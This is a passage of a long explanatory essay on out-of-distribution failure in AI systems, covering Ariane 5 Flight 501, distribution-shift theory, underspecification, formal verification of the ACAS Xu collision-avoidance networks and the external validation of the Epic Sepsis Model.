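# Out-of-distribution failure in AI systems and why it is harder to control as tasks widen

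## Design contexts, unfamiliar inputs and task scope

Out-of-distribution failure happens when an AI system fails on inputs unlike those its developers used to train and test it. A system can pass every test and still fail this way, because the tests usually come from the same conditions as the training. Conventional software has a similar problem, which engineers can trace line by line. The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 is a well-documented example.

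### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement for the main computer. The system's software was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

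One routine in that software aligned the sensors before launch. The Ariane 4 designers had let it run for about 40 seconds into flight so that a late hold in the countdown would not force a realignment taking 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The routine computed a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path, the value stayed well below this limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value exceeded the limit, and the processor reported an error and shut down, as its specification required.

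A back-up unit running in parallel, with the same hardware and software, had shut down about 0.05 seconds earlier for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail from one shared cause, so a second copy of the unit does not help. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

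The Board described both units as still healthy when they switched off. The engineers had found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that those three either had physical limits or a large margin of safety, which was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it, and the simulations of the complete flight used a software stand-in for the unit. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency (ESA) promised to switch the routine off after lift-off and to run real flight paths through the unit's electronics.

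A system's design context is the set of conditions for which people designed, trained and tested it. The design context of the alignment software included Ariane 4's flight path but not Ariane 5's. This was easy to establish after the accident because the limit was a single number that anyone could compare with the new flight path. A system that learns from examples usually contains no such number, so its developers need statistics to describe where its competence ends.

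### Error in training and error in use

Suppose a machine sorts tomatoes by colour and firmness, labelling each one ripe or unripe using a rule it learned from fruit that people had labelled. The distribution of its inputs is how often each kind of input, here each combination of colour and firmness, occurs in a given setting. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution in training or testing and the distribution in use. A new farm with other varieties would cause a shift, as would a change in the proportions of the same kinds of fruit. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was absent or very rare in the design context, such as a tomato that stays green when ripe. Generalisation is how far the learned behaviour holds on inputs that training did not include.

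Write f for the learned rule, x for an input, y for the correct answer and ℓ for the loss, which for the sorter is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Let P be the distribution of pairs (x, y) in training and Q the distribution in deployment. The expected errors are:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

E_P stands for the average over pairs drawn from P, and E_Q for the average over pairs drawn from Q. Developers minimise the average error under P in training and estimate it on held-out test data from the same source, but users care about the average error under Q. Classical learning theory also concerns error under P. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the theory as the study of how large a sample must be for training to come close to the best error achievable on the population from which the sample was drawn.

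R_P and R_Q can differ greatly. Suppose ripe green tomatoes make up 0.1% of the training fruit, and the sorter mislabels every one of them and nothing else. Then R_P is 0.1%, but on a farm where ripe green tomatoes are 30% of the crop, R_Q is 30%. If the correct answers are the same in both settings and no kind of input is more than W times as common under Q as under P, then R_Q is at most W times R_P. In this example, W is 300. If some kind of input occurs under Q but never under P, no finite W exists and this bound doesn't apply.

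A better training method does not solve this problem. Suppose the training crop contained no soft green tomatoes. On one farm, the soft green tomatoes are ripe fruit of a green variety, while on another they are unripe fruit softened by frost. The machine has the same training data on either farm, so it labels soft green tomatoes the same way on both. The share it labels correctly on one farm is the share it mislabels on the other, so on at least one farm it mislabels half of them or more. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) makes the general point that learning for a new setting without labelled examples from it can be impossible even under strong assumptions.

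The same paper separates two ways in which settings can differ. The inputs may change, the relation between input and correct answer may change, or both. The green variety is a change in the inputs. If a new buyer instead wants firmer tomatoes that survive shipping, the fruit on the belt stays the same but the correct label for some of it changes. An operator who monitors the inputs will notice the green variety, but will miss the second change until somebody compares the labels with what the buyer wants. Flight 501 had elements of both. The horizontal bias took values it had never taken on Ariane 4. The alignment routine also assumed that the rocket was standing still on its pad, where an apparent movement is a sensor error, but in flight the same reading is a real movement.

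Both changes appear in a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007 for problems with two possible answers. In the form that *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives, and with P and Q for the two settings, it runs:

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + d(P, Q) + c(P, Q)

The term d is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two settings assign to any one set of inputs. The term c is the average disagreement between the correct answers in the two settings, taken over the inputs of whichever setting gives the smaller average. For the farm with 30% green tomatoes and otherwise the same mix of fruit, c is zero and d is about 0.6, so the bound allows an error of 60%, although the true error is 30%. When the two settings share no inputs, d is 2 and the bound is uninformative, since no error rate exceeds 1. According to the survey, nobody can estimate d from finite samples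 for arbitrary distributions. The term c depends on the correct answers in the new setting, which the developer usually lacks.

Tighter bounds exist, but they require further assumptions. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes one that requires the relation between input and answer to be identical in both settings, and that weakens as the input distributions move apart. These results help identify what a developer would have to know, but they rarely supply that knowledge.

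### Two rules that fit the same data

Go back to the training crop without soft green fruit, and take out the firm red ones too. Every tomato is now either red, soft and ripe or green, firm and unripe. Two rules fit perfectly:

| Fruit | In training? | Rule 1: ripe if red | Rule 2: ripe if soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, soft | Yes | Ripe | Ripe |
| Green, firm | Yes | Unripe | Unripe |
| Green, soft | No | Unripe | Ripe |
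| Red, firm | No | Ripe | Unripe |

Both rules have an R_P of zero, and more fruit of the same two kinds would never distinguish them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many rules with about the same error on held-out data from P. Which rule it returns then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run.

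The simplest demonstration by D'Amour and colleagues uses an epidemic model. In a standard model, infections early in an outbreak grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, not β or D separately. With β = 1.3 and D = 1, the rate is 0.3 a day, and with β = 0.4 and D = 10, it is also 0.3. Both pairs of values therefore fit the first weeks equally well. In a city of a million people with no intervention, the first pair predicts a peak of about 29,000 simultaneous infections and the second about 403,000. In the simulations, the starting value that the fitting program used for D was enough to determine which kind of forecast it produced.

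They found the same pattern in real data. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic variants, using a mostly British population, and varied only which of several nearly interchangeable variants each predictor used. The predictors performed almost alike on British test data, but their performance varied widely on people outside that group. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Choosing the predictor that performed best on British data was therefore a poor way to choose one for other populations.

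D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the bad rule is the best one under P. They cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink carried real information in the training images, so any well-trained network would have used it, and two identically trained networks should fail alike. Underspecification produces networks that fail differently, some of them perhaps not at all, so an acceptable rule may be available without lowering test performance. To find it, developers need information from outside the training data. Epidemiologists, for example, use clinical measurements to narrow D and surveys of social contact to narrow β.

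### What a system may be asked to do

Another way to supply outside information is to restrict where the system works. An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the makers of an automated system intend it to work. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake. If engineers can identify a set S of situations that they know to be safe, they only need to show that EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking in any situation in S leaves the car in a situation in S. Such a proof doesn't cover situations outside S. It also requires someone to specify S, which Rueß and Burton doubt is possible in what they call open contexts, environments that nobody can specify fully enough to define the right behaviour under each set of conditions. Environments also drift after the design is finished.

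Task scope is the range of tasks, settings and actions that people allow or expect a system to handle. The tomato sorter's scope is very small. Coverage is the share of possible situations for which there is evidence or proof that the system behaves acceptably. A wider scope seems to make high coverage harder to reach.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions in an environment over several steps to complete a task. The whole sequence of observations and actions in one run is the agent's trajectory. Agents widen the scope because what they observe at each step depends on their earlier actions, so an early mistake can lead an agent into situations that its training never included. The tomato sorter doesn't have this problem, because the labels it assigns don't affect the fruit it receives later.

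Developers train a model for skill, and they also give it alignment training, which is meant to make it behave as they intend. Each kind of training has its own distribution of examples, and one may generalise further than the other.

Rueß and Burton take the last basic term, "complex system", from systems theory, where a system is complex if its parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody could predict by considering the parts and their interactions alone. Read strictly, this definition would exclude most of what engineers build, including Ariane 5, whose failure the Board reproduced in simulation once it had the right inputs. A looser definition is more useful, in which a complex system has many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to predict from the parts. Flight 501 fits this definition well enough, because the conversion, the shutdown rule and the main computer's handling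 of incoming data each followed from a defensible decision, but together they destroyed the rocket.

### The toaster and the chess program

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argue that a system with a wide enough scope needs a different kind of safety check. They wrote the chapter when most AI programs were still specialized.

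Ordinary engineering is safe to the extent that designers foresee the contexts of use. The designers of a nuclear reactor consider the events that could occur inside it, such as failing valves and rising temperatures, and design it so that none of these ends in catastrophe. A toaster's designer plans for bread, but the purpose of making toast exists in the designer's mind and is not represented in the toaster. If someone puts cloth in the slot, the heating element works exactly as before and the cloth may catch fire.

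Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, already falls outside that pattern. Chess has far too many positions for its programmers to have stored a good move for each one. They were also weaker players than Kasparov, so a program limited to moves they recognised as good would have lost to him. They had to give up predicting individual moves, but they had justified confidence that Deep Blue's moves would tend to steer the game towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call such a criterion non-local because it concerns distant consequences and leaves the particular behaviour open.

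They then turn to general systems, using human beings as the model. People do millions of different things to feed themselves, and no short description covers them all. People have also walked on the Moon, though none of their ancestors had faced anything like a vacuum. Likewise, no simple list could cover the acceptable behaviours of an AI system that worked across thousands of contexts, some of them new to everyone. Its designers would have to specify good behaviour by its results, for instance as actions whose consequences do not harm people. A design can have that property only if the system itself works out the consequences of its actions, which a toaster cannot do.

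Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore conclude that the designers of a general system must "verify what the system is trying to do", because nobody can check that it behaves safely in every operating context. They admit that this sounds odd, and compare it to an engineer who does not know whether his aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but assures everyone that the design is very safe. They see no other way to guarantee safety, and they insist that the guarantee must rest on a procedure that never declares an unsafe system safe.

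The argument is strongest in its step from behaviour to aims, because if nobody can list the situations, nobody can complete a list of approved responses. The chess comparison is weaker than it looks. The rules of chess define a win exactly and never change, and the programmers wrote that aim into Deep Blue themselves, whereas harm has no such definition. The tomato problem also applies to aims that a system acquires through training. Two aims may call for identical behaviour in every training situation and different behaviour elsewhere, so nobody can tell from good conduct in tests which of them the system has. Even a verified aim would not be enough. Deep Blue won only because it accurately calculated where its moves led, and a system with a harmless aim but poor foresight in an unfamiliar setting can still do a great deal of damage.

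The same premises also allow a more hopeful reading, in which breadth protects against failure. A system that can foresee consequences might recognise cloth and decline to heat it, and a system with experience of thousands of contexts may have met something close to the next one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give reasons for calling the general case "qualitatively different", but they offer no measurements, and measurements could in principle support either reading. For actual systems, from an aircraft network with five inputs to agents that work unsupervised for days, the question is whether a wider task scope leaves people less able to predict and correct what a system does outside its design context, or whether the training that a wide scope requires compensates for this.

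## An aircraft collision-avoidance network whose inputs can be checked in full

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks another aircraft, called the intruder, and once a second issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right. Few safety systems have a narrower task. Researchers have proved that certain properties of a neural-network version of ACAS Xu hold for every input in a given range.

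### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a table of scores for how good each advisory would be in each situation, which its designers calculated in advance by treating an encounter as a series of decisions under uncertainty. Seven quantities define a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) counts 120 million situations with five scores each. These 600 million numbers take up more than 2 GB, even after engineers had thinned out a version of hundreds of gigabytes. Modern hardware can easily handle 2 GB, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore wanted a version that would run on existing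 computers, and they considered anything under 120 MB small enough.

A neural network stores a formula instead of the entries. Julian and colleagues trained one large network to reproduce the scores, and it needed only 2.4 MB. However, it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within a second. They therefore divided the work. The time until loss of vertical separation takes nine values in the table and the previous advisory takes five, which gives 45 combinations, and they trained a small network for each. Every small network has five continuous inputs. In the early prototype that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, examined, these are:

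- ρ, the distance to the intruder, up to 60,760 feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own, the aircraft's own speed, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, from 0 to 1,200 feet per second

In simulation, the first set of small networks had 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. Julian and colleagues reduced the rate to 1.45 by making two changes to the training, but the networks still reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes shrinking the table into a graph of yes-or-no tests instead of using networks.

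### Points and regions

Julian and colleagues had a reference score for every point in the table, which few developers of learned systems have. Within the five input ranges, the only inputs new to the networks lie between those points. A program can detect an input outside the ranges with ten comparisons, one for each end of each range.

If a tester tries 100 evenly spaced values of each of the five inputs, there are 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ combinations, which a computer can evaluate in under three hours at a million per second. But the distances on this grid are more than 600 feet apart, and none falls between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, where Katz and colleagues wanted to check the network's response to an intruder straight ahead. With 1,000 values of each input, the distances are about 61 feet apart, but the same computer would need about 32 years to evaluate the 10¹⁵ combinations. Even then, the tester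 would not know for certain how the network behaves between the tested points.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs with two possible values each, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images. Most of these are meaningless speckle, so the total is larger than the number of images a classifier will ever encounter. But nobody has a formula that separates the meaningful images from the rest, so a tester cannot just skip the speckle.

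A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a statement about all the points in a region at once. Katz and colleagues described the intruder straight ahead, and flying towards the aircraft, with a few inequalities (the angles are in radians):

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

In their version the lowest score marks the best advisory, so the property to prove is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score in this region. If the property holds, it holds at every point in the region, including the infinitely many between any two grid points. It also holds however often each point occurs in flight, so no distribution shift inside the region can invalidate it, a guarantee that the error bounds for shifted distributions don't offer.

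### How Reluplex finds a violation or rules one out

Each hidden unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It adds up values from the previous layer using fixed weights, passes the sum on if it is positive, and outputs 0 otherwise. Fixing which case applies to each unit reduces the whole network to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, adds the opposite of the desired property to the equations and looks for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property. If no solution exists, the property holds throughout the region.

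Katz and colleagues illustrate the search with a tiny network that has one input x, two ReLU units and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the question is whether an x between 0 and 1 can produce a y of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0. This makes y too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The third equation then fails, so Reluplex raises h₁ to 0.5 to restore it. But h₁ no longer matches x, so Reluplex raises x to 0.5. With x = 0.5, h₂ is 0 and every constraint holds, so x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex repaired one inconsistency at a time and never had to examine the two cases of a unit separately.

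The solver sometimes has to split a problem into cases. Suppose it is checking that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. Either unit could be on or off in that range, so the solver considers two cases. If x is positive or zero, then y = x, and if x is negative, then y = −x. Both cases are linear and y cannot exceed 1 in either, so the property holds for every x in the range, including values that nobody has tested.

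The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLU units each, in six layers, so splitting every unit would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. Reluplex does much better than this on the ACAS Xu networks. It splits a unit only after five repairs have failed to settle it, and each split narrows the values that other units can take. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

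### What Katz and colleagues proved

They tested ten properties. The times below are totals for the runs that finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
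| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
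| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 combinations of network and property in about ten days of computing. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault in the network, whose advisory differed from the table's, as simulations had already suggested. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain it. The 35 violations of property 2 arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even for a distant intruder. The researchers report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the fault was in the written property.

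They also measured how proof time depends on the size of the region. For five chosen input points, they tested whether the advisory could change if no input value moved by more than δ. At one of these points, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1. The larger region has 100,000 times the volume, but the proof took only about 2,400 times as long, so proof time grew much more slowly than the time needed to check points at a fixed density. Proofs over larger regions are still slow because more units could be either on or off.

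### What the proofs leave open

A proof covers only the properties someone has specified. For 40 of the 45 networks, Katz and colleagues tested only properties 1 to 4, whose regions together occupy about 0.02% of the volume of the five input ranges. Volume is a crude measure, because the two regions with an intruder close ahead are tiny but matter far more than most of the rest. Still, the proofs don't rule out a wrong turn outside the tested regions. Requiring the networks to agree with the table everywhere would close this gap, but it would also prevent them from improving on the table. In one simulated encounter, the networks of Julian and colleagues avoided a near collision because they raised the alarm seven seconds before the table did.

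Sensor error is harder to deal with than it looks. The networks receive estimates of where the intruder is. In the design of Julian and colleagues, the system takes several plausible states, gives each a weight, and picks the advisory with the best weighted average score. Suppose it has two equally likely estimates, with these invented scores, and the lowest score is the best:

| | Clear of conflict | Turn left | Turn right |
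|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate A | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Estimate B | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 5 |

"Clear of conflict" has the best average score, although it is not the best advisory under either estimate. A proof that the network never ranks "clear of conflict" first in a region therefore does not show that the complete system never chooses it there. A proof that the network always ranks one particular turn first does apply to the complete system, provided that every estimate lies inside the region and goes to the same network. When the system adds up the scores for several intruders, it can also choose an advisory that the network does not rank first for any of them.

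All ten properties also concern a single moment. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the aircraft's position and so the next input, and on the intruder's own decisions. Proving that the aircraft stay apart therefore requires a model of how both move. Other researchers had identified situations in which a table-based controller of the same family could not lead to a collision, and Katz and colleagues left combining that method with their own to future work. Julian and colleagues simulated ten million whole encounters, but they acknowledge that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

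Finally, the proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. In the double-precision format that Reluplex uses, 10¹⁶ + 1 comes out as 10¹⁶. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 steps of a certain kind and restored the equations when it passed 10⁻⁶, but they say this does not guarantee a correct answer. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) built a method that efficiently finds inputs for which a verifier's claim of robustness is false, and constructed networks that mislead another type of verifier. The false claims they found concerned synthetic inputs. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations around unaltered test images, within the distance that the verifier had certified as safe.

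Rounding probably poses little practical risk for ACAS Xu, because these attacks search for inputs where two answers almost tie, and ordinary encounters are unlikely to produce such inputs. The risk can't be dismissed entirely, though, because the Ariane 5 flight software also represented a number in a format that its designers had wrongly judged sufficient.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

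Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a yearly contest that included the original ten ACAS Xu properties. The organisers tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which brought the total to 186 cases. Three programs solved every case within the limit of 116 seconds per case, proving that the property held in 139 and was violated in 47. These include the five cases on which Reluplex ran out of time. The most significant of the five is property 7, which covers the entire range of all five inputs. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware, as all three programs ran on machines with graphics processors.

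The results are weaker for image classifiers. On networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, which sort small photographs into 100 classes, the best program settled 80% of the questions. On a set of deliberately difficult questions about other image networks, the best result was 63%. Neither figure is a typical success rate, because the organisers of the first set had removed the easiest questions, and the 60 questions in the second included 18 that the eventual winner had already failed to answer in 1,000 seconds.

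The properties checked for image networks are also much narrower than those for ACAS Xu. Nobody can describe "a pedestrian ahead" with inequalities on pixels, so most of these properties state only that small changes to the pixels of one test image won't alter the network's answer. Developers can train a network to make such properties easier to prove, but this reduces its accuracy. One network in the contest, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, classified 83.5% of its unaltered test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier proved that the answer stays correct under any such change. A version of the same design trained for changes of 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

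A few of the contest's tasks address the gaps in the ACAS Xu proofs. One covers a realistic kind of distribution shift, in which handwritten digits slant more than usual. Its proposers put a second network in front of the classifier to generate the slanted images, so a proof covers only the slants that this network can produce. Another set of tasks concerns closed loops. Programs must determine whether a controlled system that starts in a safe set of states always stays there, the same condition as for Rueß and Burton's emergency brake. Three programs settled all 12 of these tasks, but the systems have only two to six state variables, and the proposers had to supply the equations of motion.

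The verifiers make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winning program and 94 for the fourth-place program. They also tightened the rounding rules in 2026 because the earlier tolerance could have let two contradictory answers both count as correct.

The transformers in the contest, the type of network behind today's chat models, were image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their proposers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so difficult to verify. The contest problems closest to a chatbot tested whether a program recognises that a user is asking if it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The verifier has to prove that this small network gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the lists for rewordings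 that the proposers generated. The proof does not cover the language model or any rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

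## A hospital sepsis model outside the records it was built on

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the condition becomes obvious. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the American health-records company Epic Systems, produces one number for this disease. Its task is about as narrow as ACAS Xu's, but when researchers tested it at a hospital outside its training data, it did much worse than Epic had reported.

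### How the model produces an alert

The original model is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small during training. The inputs, taken from the patient's electronic record, include demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Epic fitted the weights to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

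The software recalculates the score several times an hour and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6.

Epic reported accuracy as an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The company's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

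### The Michigan validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Michigan had not supplied any of the training data. The researchers identified sepsis from clinical criteria in the records and found that the model's scores before onset predicted it with an AUC of 0.63.

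With the alert threshold at 6, their totals give these counts of hospitalisations:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. If clinicians had reassessed patients at every repeated alert, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

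Even the 843 correct alerts overstate the benefit, because the patient received timely antibiotics anyway in all but 183 of those cases. These 183 are 7% of all sepsis cases. Some news coverage wrongly described them as 7% of the cases that clinicians had missed, a figure that was not reported.

Epic replied that the alert threshold in the study was low (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more cases of sepsis. It would not have changed the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank patients with sepsis above those without it and doesn't depend on any threshold.

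### Why the failure was silent

Everyone could see that Ariane 5 had failed, but the sepsis model's failures are harder to notice. When it misses a patient with sepsis, staff see the same screen as they do for a patient without it. They often recognise and treat the illness themselves, so nothing draws attention to the missing alert. False alerts are easier to notice, but staff expect some from any screening tool. An alert that arrives after a doctor has ordered antibiotics can even look like a success.

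Checking the inputs against their permitted ranges, which works for ACAS Xu, would not have revealed the problem. A temperature or blood count can be ordinary and still mean something different in another group of patients. There was also no table of reference answers for every situation, as there is for ACAS Xu. The Michigan researchers had to go through completed records from one health system, decide which patients had developed sepsis and when, and compare that with the model's stored scores. Their result could not have come from Epic's original data.

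### Different patients or a faulty design

Part of the explanation is that hospitals treat different patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A higher rate of sepsis does not by itself lower the AUC, which compares one patient who has sepsis with one who does not. But a hospital full of very ill people has many patients without sepsis whose records closely resemble those of patients with it, which is a distribution shift in the inputs.

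The pandemic caused another shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that alerts rose sharply when COVID-19 arrived, although patient numbers had fallen.

Recording habits may also differ. If one hospital measures lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, only when a doctor suspects sepsis, while another measures it in everyone who arrives at the emergency department, a lactate order is a strong sign of sepsis only in the first hospital. This change in the relation between input and correct answer is also distribution shift. The explanation is plausible, but the published validations of the original model don't measure how much it contributed.

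The definition of sepsis is a separate problem, because Epic identified cases from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but says that a definition based only on billing codes is imprecise and has little clinical meaning. An external study that did use diagnostic codes found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. That study took place at another hospital, so the definition may not explain the whole difference in AUC.

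*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three common clinical definitions of sepsis to the same patients and the same scores from the second version of the model. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. A reported AUC therefore means little without the definition. At Michigan, the correct answers had shifted between training and use, but billing codes were a poor target even at the original hospitals.

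The remaining explanation concerns inputs that reflect what clinicians had already noticed. The original model counts antibiotics among its inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises, and if the patient meets the formal criteria an hour later, a standard evaluation counts this as a successful prediction. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the model depended on such cases. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations and took the highest score from three different periods:

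| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance before there was any sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. Some of the drop came from having less information early in a hospital stay. To estimate how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Early prediction is evidently hard for any model, but Epic's also seems to have relied on clinicians' suspicions.

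This reliance is a design fault that would also make the model less useful at the three original health systems. Test data from those systems would not reveal the fault, because doctors there also order antibiotics before the formal criteria are met. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore reflects both a real loss of accuracy at a new hospital and a starting figure that was probably too high. None of these studies measures how much each contributes.

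### Older evidence from X-rays and kidney disease

Researchers had already found similar problems in other medical models. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes neural networks trained on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. The network trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

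The higher figure is misleading. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily learn to do this. Zech and colleagues trained another network that identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. Within each system, the combined network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

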